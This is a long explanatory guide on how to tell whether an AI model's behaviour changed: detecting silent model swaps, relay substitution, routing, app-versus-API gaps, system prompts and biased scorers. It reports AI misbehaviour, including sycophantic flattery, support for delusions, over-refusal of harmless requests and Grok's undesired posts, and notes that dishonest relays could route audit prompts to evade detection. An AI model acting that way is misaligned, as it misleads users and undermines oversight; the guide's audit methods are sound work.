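Identical requests often don't return identical answers, because the scores a model gives to possible next words fluctuate. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different score. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks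 and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages.

In the example, a fluctuation of 0.02 would be enough to put the second token ahead. Each token influences the ones after it, so a swap near the start can change the whole answer. A model with unchanged weights could therefore answer a borderline question about knives on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, even at temperature zero.

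Running the replay's prompts through A twice within the same hour measures this noise. Two runs a week apart also reflect any changes to the servers during that week. If outputs from the runs a week apart differ clearly more than outputs from the runs within the same hour, something changed under the same snapshot name.

A *permutation test* makes "clearly larger" precise. The investigator pools the two runs' answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference between the groups. They repeat this a thousand times and count how many splits gave a difference at least as large as the one between the original runs. If 10 did, chance alone would produce such a difference about 1% of the time.

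### Detecting a change behind a fixed name

Outsiders can also run this comparison continuously by repeatedly sending the same small test to a service. Several methods exist, differing mainly in what information the service has to provide.

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each leading candidate for the next token. These numbers provide far more information than the answer alone. If an update lowers a token's probability from 50% to 45%, detecting the change reliably by counting answers would take well over a thousand answers from each version. The log probability moves from −0.69 to −0.80, which a handful of readings can reveal if the readings vary little.

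The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x", requests a single token, and saves the log probabilities. After repeating this in two periods, it computes:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens observed. A permutation test then shows whether *S* is larger than would be expected if the model hadn't changed. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less, was harder to detect.

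The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. However, the researchers counted only large jumps, at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, so they could have missed smaller ones. They asked some of the providers what had happened. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply.

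Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the answer. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights rarely alters it. The method therefore uses prompts on which two tokens almost tie. It finds them by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping any that give more than one answer. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the prompt then gives only one of those answers.

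One such prompt is not enough, because with an even tie, three repeats will all agree a quarter of the time by luck. The researchers used five prompts, which lowers the chance of this happening on all of them to about 1 in 1,000. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. In January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Developers who had not read the changelog were using a new model under the old name.

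An hourly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time will raise about one false alarm a day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Stability Monitor, that addresses this problem. It sends a fixed set of prompts, converts each short answer into a list of numbers, and measures how far the new answers as a group lie from a baseline group. It then combines the evidence from successive readings, using a statistical rule that allows for repeated testing, and raises an alarm when the combined evidence passes a threshold.

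To test the monitor, the researchers altered a model they hosted themselves. The monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly reading, but it needed 18 readings to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, they monitored several companies serving the same open model, Kimi K2. Almost every reading at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, which made the model, stayed stable throughout. The following month the monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed, a change that involves no new weights.

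### Checking a reseller

Relay services, which resell access to many companies' models, have a motive to substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer is paying for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. It relies on models favouring certain answers even when asked to choose at random. One model may favour the number 7, for example, and another 42.

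The tester asks the relay five questions of this kind, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the official API. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts for each question. A formula then combines the five results so that weak results on some questions don't hide strong evidence from another.

The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models as the claimed model and the one actually answering. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. That figure mostly reflects how well the test detects substitutes, because 15 of the 16 possible answering models were substitutes. A test that always reported a substitute would be right 94% of the time, and one that is right 99.5% of the time could still wrongly flag up to 8% of honest services.

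Changed settings can cause many more false alarms. When the researchers still used DeepSeek Flash but added instructions about the style or format of its answers, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. A relay that adds its own system prompt could therefore fail the test while serving the right model. All these trials used controlled endpoints, so they don't show how many commercial relays cheat.

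The requirements and results of the four methods are as follows. AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | AUC of 0.92 over 290 altered versions of five models |
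| Near-tied prompts | A visible first token, and prompts that nearly tie (found on 78% of 131 endpoints) | $2.20 a year on the same basis | AUC of 0.90 overall, 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning |
| Stability Monitor | Text answers and an earlier baseline | 800 short requests per reading | Detected all five kinds of change, four of them at the next reading |
| Relay test | Text answers and trusted access to the claimed model | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit of 250 requests, plus $0.06 to $0.96 once for the stored answers | More than 99.5% correct verdicts for four claimed models |

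None of these methods can show which trait changed, or whether any trait changed enough for a user to notice. A change in the response to "x" has no particular connection to warmth or refusals, and a test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect harmless maintenance. An alarm is most useful for its date. If B's endpoint triggers one halfway through a replay, the company should compare B's refusals before and after that date. If they match, the change probably did not matter for this complaint.

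### How routing imitates a change in a trait

Suppose the company had never released B. Snapshot A, which refuses 4% of harmless requests, still answers most people in the chat app, but a new routing rule sends 10% of requests to a smaller model that refuses 34%. The app's overall refusal rate becomes:

0.10 × 34% + 0.90 × 4% = 3.4% + 3.6% = 7%

On a weekly chart, this would look as if the model had become stricter, though no weights had changed. An investigator can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much of a real increase routing could explain. Each percentage point of traffic sent to the smaller model adds 0.3 points to the refusal rate, so a rise of 5 points would require about 17% of requests to go there. If only 2% of logged requests did, routing accounts for 0.6 points, and the other 4.4 need another explanation.

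Routing shows up in the data as a difference between groups of requests. In this example, the overall refusal rate is 7%, but when the company sorts the answers by the model name in the log, one group has a rate of 34% and the other 4%. If new weights had caused the rise, the rate would have gone up among answers that all came from the same model.

Outsiders may not see the model name, but the smaller model will probably differ in other ways too. If most of the refusals were also unusually fast or written in a different style, that suggests a second model wrote them.

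Repeating each prompt many times can also help distinguish random routing from new weights. Suppose there are 400 harmless prompts, and each model either always or never refuses a given prompt. Suppose also that the smaller model refuses everything A refuses. If about a tenth of requests are randomly routed to the smaller model, 16 prompts are always refused, 120 are refused about a tenth of the time, and 264 are never refused. New weights with the same 7% average would always refuse 28 prompts and never refuse the other 372. This pattern is only supporting evidence, because a single real model may refuse a borderline prompt one time in ten.

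Refusal rates can also differ between users. If the router keeps each account on one model, a tenth of users will get refusals constantly while the rest notice nothing, and the two groups may argue online about whether the model has changed. A router that chooses by topic is harder to spot. If it sends every question about knives to the smaller model, the result looks the same as if a single model had become overcautious about knives. Checking the logged model name would reveal the cause, as would replaying the same questions on pinned A.

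A single check that reaches the right model is weak evidence that every request does. If 10% of requests go to the wrong model at random, there is still a 35% chance that ten checks will all reach the right one. It takes 29 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

When the log doesn't include model names, the relay test can estimate the share of substituted requests. It finds the mixture of two models' usual answers that best fits the answers received. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the typical error was about 6 percentage points for an even mixture with 250 requests, and under 2 points for every mixture they reported with 2,500. The estimate applies only to the test questions, which a dishonest relay operator might detect and send to the genuine model. An app's router might also treat "pick a number" differently from a real conversation.

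### Two incidents

In August 2025, a fault in the software that runs the weights degraded Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, according to Anthropic's status page. Anyone who replayed prompts during those hours to compare Opus 4.1 with another snapshot could have blamed the weights for the fault, and checking the model name would not have revealed the mistake. The fault lasted for less than 8% of the month, so a monthly average would have hidden most of its effect. The live study of near-tied prompts would also have excluded it, because the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Checking every hour would have given 56 chances to detect it.

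Such faults can go unnoticed for much longer. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 rest on much weaker evidence. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* ("OpenAI begins to fix GPT-6 Astra's loss of intelligence", 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how praise turned to complaints within days of the release. Citing forum posts, it claims that many Chinese-language users' requests went to low-end models, but it includes no request logs and quotes no statement from OpenAI. Its evidence for a fix is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software, which some users said had helped, but a software update can change many things besides routing.

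The report also recommends a web page that supposedly identifies a model from the random numbers it picks. The relay test uses the same principle, but it needs 250 answers under fixed settings, and a different system prompt alone can make it fail. Answers pasted from an app are therefore weak evidence of which model produced them.

Users had reasons to suspect routing. When GPT-5 launched, many people thought it was a single model, but it was a group of weaker and stronger models behind a router (Fortune, 2025). But some people who thought they were using Astra may have been in the ordinary chat window, where it wasn't available to Plus subscribers. They could use it only in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode (Notebookcheck).

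OpenAI's published guidance does not establish which model answered users. OpenAI promised that Codex would not silently switch models through the button that offers a retry with a faster model, but that promise was about GPT-5.6, an earlier model, and covered only that button. Outsiders also could not easily compare Astra with its launch version, because OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed only the name "gpt-6-astra" and no dated snapshot.

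Logs showing the model name for the same prompts, sent during the same hours from affected and unaffected accounts, would be much better evidence. The rerouting remains an allegation until someone produces such logs or OpenAI confirms it.

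## Comparing the app, the coding tool and the API

In the replay through the API, B refused 9% of harmless requests and A refused 4%. But most of the people complaining use the chat app, where a system prompt, a router and perhaps a safety classifier also affect what they see. Sending the same prompts through the app, the coding tool and the API helps show how much these layers contribute.

If the app, the coding tool and the API all use the new snapshot, a change in the weights should affect all three, while a change to the app's system prompt should affect only the app. Suppose refusals of harmless requests rise from 4% to 9% in the API, from 3% to 7% in the coding tool, and from 6% to 18% in the app. The new weights probably increased refusals in all three, and something in the app, most likely its revised system prompt, probably added to the rise there.

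The investigator should compare the *change* on each surface. The levels often differ even when nobody has updated anything.

### How far surfaces differ without an update

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the chat app and the API. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, opened a new chat every time, and turned off memory and tools where they could. Across nine tests, answers through the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

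The gap was largest on a test of flattery, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version that reverses the perspective, so that the poster is now at fault. A model that sides with the poster both times counts as flattering. On average, the systems avoided flattery on 79.1% of the pairs in the API and 67.2% in the app. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 72.6% and 44.2%. An investigator who tested A through the API and B in the app could therefore report that flattery rose by about 12 points even if A and B were the same model.

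The evidence that apps are stricter about sensitive topics is weaker. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through the web app and the API. They concluded that the apps restrict answers more, but their judges disagreed widely about how often. For ChatGPT, Claude Haiku rated the app's answer as more restricted in 78 cases and the API's in 5. GPT-4o's counts were 18 and 13, and the human annotators' were 3 and 1. Chance could easily produce both of these differences. ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long in the app, which may have influenced the judges. The study included no harmless statements for comparison, so it provides little evidence about refusals of ordinary requests.

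Search results can also differ. The Decoder reports on a German study of more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about the news. The API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites than the web app did, unless the question asked for varied sources.

### Running the comparison

The first step is to list what changed in the app, the coding tool and the API, and when. Companies may spread this information over several pages. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) cover the API and direct readers to separate logs for the apps and for Claude Code, its coding tool. Putting the entries from all these logs in date order shows which changes came before the complaints.

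The next step is to confirm that the app, the coding tool and the API run the same model. According to OpenAI's release notes (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra is available in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode but not in ordinary chat. Someone who compared Terra in Codex with ordinary chat would be comparing different models.

Each prompt's text must match exactly. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that one extra space or line break can change an answer. Apps can also alter what a user enters. Wang and colleagues had their software type the prompts rather than paste them, because one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment.

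Coding tools are harder to match because they add their own text while they work. Willison (2026) describes two prompt files that Codex inserts at the end of a turn when the user has set it a goal. For questions like the one about kitchen knives, the investigator can start a new session in an empty folder, which at least keeps the user's files out of the input.

Apps are also slow to test. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that rate, 400 prompts with five answers each would take 40 hours. Lipphardt and colleagues could not get their automated browser to work, so they entered the prompts by hand. App providers may also prohibit automated use.

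Getting answers from A in the app is often the hardest part, because the app may offer only B after the release. If nobody saved answers before the update, the investigator has to rebuild the old app by sending its system prompt to A through the API.

### Finding the system prompt

Some companies publish their prompts. Anthropic keeps several dated entries for some models, so an investigator can see how the text changed, but not every chat uses the published version. In 2025, after an unauthorized edit to the prompt of its chatbot Grok, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

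Being able to read the system prompt can make testing almost unnecessary. In February 2025, users of X noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking for approval.

When the system prompt is secret, it is best to test the real product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) advises building a copy only if the auditor lacks the resources to test the product itself. The auditor should then ask which model the product uses, what its system prompt contains, and whether it has separate filters. A copy built on the wrong model probably won't resemble the product. The paper's example of a good product to copy is Khanmigo,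 a paid tutoring chatbot with no API. The model it uses is publicly known, and a tester might be able to get the chatbot to reveal its prompt.

Text obtained this way needs checking, since a model can invent a prompt. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) gives an example from the API, where developers might expect no prompt except their own. GPT-5 gave the current date although Willison had not supplied it. Another user had extracted a longer text that set "oververbosity", a measure of how detailed answers should be, to 3 out of 10. Willison found the same unusual term in prompts that had leaked earlier from ChatGPT. When asked for its current oververbosity setting, the model answered "about 3/10", although the question had not mentioned a number. This is good evidence that the setting existed, but not that the whole extracted text was accurate.

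Even with a plausible prompt, the API may not reproduce the app's behavior. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating prompts to their API requests and repeated the tests. The figures below are from the flattery test, where a higher number means less flattery.

| Model | API alone | API with circulating prompt | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
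| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The added prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking close to its app, but it made Gemini more flattering than its app and moved Opus further from its app. Across all the tests, the average gap between the API and the app fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The prompts may have been old or incomplete. The researchers also varied the sampling settings, which made no detectable difference, and the amount of reasoning, which mattered in one of eight trials. The remaining possible explanations include routing, the serving software and different model weights in the app, none of which the researchers could observe.

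An investigator who builds a copy should therefore send a sample of prompts to both the live app and the copy before relying on the copy. If B refuses 18% of harmless requests in the app and 10% in the copy, the copy is missing something important.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three product-layer changes that Anthropic blamed for the complaints about Claude Code also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

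| Change | In force | Models affected | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| System prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

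Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had made answers slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, and the company added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting because users said they preferred it.

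The bug came from an attempt to make resuming a session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files and using tools with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

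The third change came with a new model. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code that day got new weights and a new prompt at the same time.

These changes looked like one broad decline because they reached different people at different times. Users who had set the effort by hand avoided the first, and those who never returned to an old session avoided the second. The two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Both had ended before the length limit arrived, so some users could have seen Claude Code recover for a few days and then get worse again. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

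Anthropic missed the bug in code reviews, automated tests and its staff's own use of the product, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

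The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it ran ablations on individual lines of the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary, so the 3% is hard to interpret. It also says the limit caused the problem in combination with other changes to the prompt.

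This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its models had not declined. Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that the API was unaffected, but does not explain how. The account gives dates and version numbers and describes an embarrassing bug, which makes it easier to check than a general denial. Developers who had saved API answers from before March could have tested the central claim.

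A replay through the API with its usual settings would have shown nothing wrong in any of those weeks. But an investigator could probably have reproduced all three problems through the API by sending the same lower effort setting, instruction to delete reasoning, and length limit that Claude Code sent.

### Crossing the weights with the prompt

When new weights and a new prompt are released together, testing every combination of old and new separates their effects. Anthropic did this on a small scale in its ablation, testing the prompt with two models. The drop was 3% for both, so the prompt seems to have done similar damage with either set of weights.

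In the invented case, the company sets up a test version of its chat app and sends the same 400 harmless prompts through it four times, once for each combination. It collects five answers to every prompt. The refusal rates are:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights (A) | 6% | 12% |
| New weights (B) | 11% | 18% |

The total rise is 12 percentage points, and it divides as follows:

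weights alone: 11 − 6 = 5 points

prompt alone: 12 − 6 = 6 points

combination: 18 − 6 − 5 − 6 = 1 point

The last point is the extra rise that appears only when the model and the prompt are both new. For example, the new prompt might tell the model to decline when it is unsure, and B might be unsure more often than A.

The 5 points attributed to the weights match the rise in the API replay, which used no system prompt, so the two tests support each other.

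Reversing the changes one at a time gives slightly different figures. Restoring only the old prompt would lower the rate from 18% to 11%, a fall of 7 points. Restoring only the old weights would lower it to 12%, a fall of 6 points. The falls add up to 13 points because both include the one point that occurs only when both changes are present. A company that says "the prompt caused half the rise" should explain which calculation it used.

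The effect of combining the new weights and the new prompt also depends on the scale. The new weights multiply the refusal rate by about 1.8 and the new prompt doubles it, so if the effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 22%. The actual rate is lower, so on this scale combining them reduces refusals relative to what their separate effects predict. Percentage points are better here because they measure how many extra refusals users receive.

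The one-point combination effect is too small to distinguish from chance. If each difference between two combinations of weights and prompt has a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the API replay, the 95% interval is about 2 to 8 points for the effect of the weights and 3 to 9 for the effect of the prompt. The combination effect is the difference between two such differences. If their errors are independent, its standard error is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 5. The company would need around 14,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true combination effect of 1 point. It can conclude that both the weights and the prompt contributed, but not that they reinforced each other.

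The company can then check the result in the live app by giving B with the old prompt to a random tenth of users. For those users, B should refuse about 11% of the same 400 prompts. If the rate stays near 18%, the test version's result doesn't hold in the live app, perhaps because another change went live with the new prompt.

Some combinations may test a model unfairly. Companies often adjust a prompt to a particular model, and a prompt written for B may suit A badly, which would inflate the 12% figure. But such mismatches also occur in real products. Anthropic wrote its length limit while preparing for Opus 4.7 and applied it to the two older models as well. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since three changes, each either on or off, require eight.

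The combined effect can be large in real models. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat app. For each of the four pairings of model and interface, another model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants scored every reply for undesirable behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, and for desirable behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. The table gives the average scores per reply.

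| | Undesirable behaviour, API | Undesirable behaviour, app | Suggesting help, API | Suggesting help, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

The newer model lowered the score for undesirable behaviour by 10.75 in the API and by 5.14 in the app. If the four groups are treated as independent, the interval for the difference between these reductions is about 1.4 to 9.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Suggestions of help increased greatly in the API but hardly at all in the app. Any description of the new model's effect therefore needs to specify whether it was measured in the app or the API.

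This comparison separates the possible causes less well than the invented one, because the researchers could not control the weights and the prompt separately. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name for ChatGPT-5 pointed to the snapshot the app was then using, but outsiders could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same weights.

### When the surfaces mislead

A shift that appears only in the app usually comes from the product layer, but the app may also run a different snapshot of the model. Wang and colleagues could not rule this out for any of their seven systems, which they call a central limitation. In the invented case, the company can check its own logs. An outsider who finds extra refusals only in the app can conclude only that the cause lies somewhere in the app's service, which could include its weights.

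The opposite mistake is to blame the weights for a shift that appears on every surface when a shared prompt or filter caused it. GPT-5, for example, has a hidden prompt in the API. If the company had given B a similar prompt asking for shorter answers, B could seem colder on every surface, even in a replay that supposedly used no system prompt. Retesting pinned A on the same day will reveal a new prompt or filter if it applies to both snapshots. If it applies only to B, A will look normal and testers will wrongly blame the weights. The company can find out by running B without the prompt or filter. Outsiders can sometimes recognise a filter by the code it returns with a refusal.

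A prompt can also hide a change in the weights. In July 2025, Grok 4 often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive topics. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had added an instruction about such questions to the system prompt and said that a fix to the model itself was still in progress. If the instruction worked, users would have stopped seeing these searches while the tendency remained in the weights.

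If the same shift appears in the app, the coding tool and the API, and shared layers have been ruled out, the change is in the weights. It could still have come from the new safety examples or general training drift rather than trait coupling, because all three would affect B on every surface. Testing more surfaces would not help to choose between them.

A shift that disappears when the prompt is removed could still be due to coupling. A prompt meant to produce one trait can bring out another that the model has learned to associate with it. For example, prompting a model to be warm also made it less reliable. xAI may have encountered something similar in July 2025, when Grok began posting replies that the company called undesired. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI says it ran ablations on the prompt and identified three lines as responsible. One encouraged Grok not to worry about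 offending "people who are politically correct", but the others were instructions to match the tone of a post and to reply in an engaging, human way. Grok may have learned to associate that style with other behaviour during training, or it may have followed badly worded instructions too literally. Deleting the lines would stop the replies in either case, but if the traits are linked in the weights, another prompt for a similar style could bring the behaviour back.

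## Measuring whether an untargeted trait moves with the targeted one

The replay through the API showed that B refuses more harmless requests than A. The complaint about coldness is harder to check, because warmth and flattery can look alike. A reply that begins "What a lovely poem" may be warm, flattering or both. If the scorer can't tell warmth from flattery, the two traits will seem to move together even if only one of them changed.

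### Choosing the traits

Before anyone compares answers, the investigator should write down four groups of traits.

| Group | In the invented case | What a shift would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted trait | Undeserved praise | The fix worked |
| Traits named in complaints | Warmth; refusing harmless requests | Users noticed a real change |
| Traits that a theory of coupling says should move | Agreement with false beliefs; enthusiasm | The theory passed a test it could have failed |
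| Traits that should stay the same | Skill at arithmetic; choice of British or American spelling | Drift, or a faulty scorer |

The targeted trait may need several measures. OpenAI said the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A fix could reduce praise without changing the other behaviours, so the company should score praise separately from agreement with false claims.

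Hunter and colleagues pushed three models towards many different traits and looked at which traits rose and fell together. In all three models, sycophancy grouped with narcissism, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence, while agreeableness and caring about the user belonged to a separate group. If B resembles those models, reducing its flattery should also make it less boastful but won't necessarily make it less caring.

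Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, compared patterns of activity inside four models. The pattern for sycophancy was most similar to the one for extraversion and almost unrelated to the one for emotionality. These results are preliminary and come from models with at most 3 billion weights, but they suggest that making a model less flattering might make it less lively without making it less empathetic. Users could call either change "cold", so the company should score enthusiasm and attention to feelings separately.

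### When the scorer links the traits

A scorer who reads "The second verse doesn't work" and marks the reply as unflattering may also mark it as cold because it seemed harsh. Psychologists call this spread of one judgment to other qualities a halo effect. If B gives blunt answers more often than A, it will score lower on both flattery and warmth, even if it is just as friendly.

Language models that score answers are prone to similar mistakes. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), they often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that its scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. That alone doesn't prove a halo effect, since good answers may be both correct and well written.

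*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) removed the effect of real differences in quality from essay scores before measuring the halo. Across 12 models, scores on separate criteria still had an average correlation of 0.26. Switching to human raters would not solve the problem, because on each of two sets of essays, one of the two trained human raters showed a halo at least as strong as any model's.

A simple precaution is to score each trait in a separate request, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs to avoid halo effects. This keeps a reply's flattery score from influencing its warmth score. But a blunt sentence in the reply could still affect the warmth score, so the company also needs to test the scorer on replies with known traits.

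Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran such a test on ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark that counts acknowledging a user's feelings as one sign of sycophancy. For each of 50 questions, they had a model write two replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other sided with the user. ELEPHANT's scorer for acknowledgment flagged 100% of the honest replies and 96% of the sycophantic ones.

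The researchers then kept the honest conclusion and varied the style. The same scorer flagged 94% of the warm replies and 8% of the cold ones. If a company used it to measure flattery, a model that had only become colder would appear far less flattering. ELEPHANT also has a scorer for whether a reply accepts the user's framing. That scorer did better on the matched pairs, flagging 10% of the honest replies and 88% of the others. But it flagged at least 70% of replies in every style, including the honest ones.

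The company can build its own version of this test with four replies to each question: warm and flattering, warm and candid, cool and flattering, cool and candid. A good flattery scorer gives the two candid replies the same mark, and a good warmth scorer does the same for the two warm replies. People should check that each reply has the intended traits, preferably by comparing replies side by side. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that people gave very different absolute ratings of empathy but tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic.

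A scorer can match human labels without measuring the intended trait, so high agreement alone does not show that the scorer is valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scorers that did not measure the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### How far warmth fell

The company's scorer rates the warmth of each answer from 0 to 100, using a definition that excludes praise. Over the same 400 prompts, the average falls from 70 for A to 52 for B. The prompt-by-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 24 points:

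standard error = 24 / √400 = 1.2 points

95% interval = 18 ± 1.96 × 1.2 = 15.6 to 20.4 points

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The share of flattering answers also fell by 18 points, from 30% to 12%, but the match is a coincidence. One figure is a share of answers and the other is an average score, so they don't show that the two traits changed by the same amount.

The four-reply test helps to estimate how much of the fall the scorer could have created. Suppose that removing the praise from a warm reply, and changing nothing else, lowers its warmth score by 10 points. The share of answers with flattery fell by 18 points, so this error would contribute:

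0.18 × 10 = 1.8 points

That leaves about 16 points. Missing praise could explain the whole fall only if the scorer deducted 100 points, the entire scale, each time praise was missing. Candid criticism could be a bigger problem, because B may criticise in many answers where A neither praised nor criticised. The company should use the same method to measure how much criticism changes the score, and count how often each snapshot criticises.

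Another check uses prompts that give the model nothing to praise or criticise, such as a question about cooking rice. If B is colder on these prompts too, the scorer's reaction to praise or criticism can't be the reason.

### The warmth study in *Nature*

The most detailed published evidence of a link comes from a change in the other direction, making models warmer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, is the warmth study introduced earlier as a preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. In that version, the researchers started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of the chatbot's 3,667 replies, then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them.

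To measure warmth, the researchers used GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely each reply was to follow a phrase such as "My friend said" than one such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. Their ratings matter because Shi and colleagues later found that the automatic measure picked the reply people considered more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% when GPT-4o was the scorer. Empathy and warmth are not identical, but the automatic measure would be weak evidence on its own.

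The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, plus 125 on disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The 7.43-point average mentioned earlier comes from a regression that accounted for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages, so the regression figure is safer to quote.

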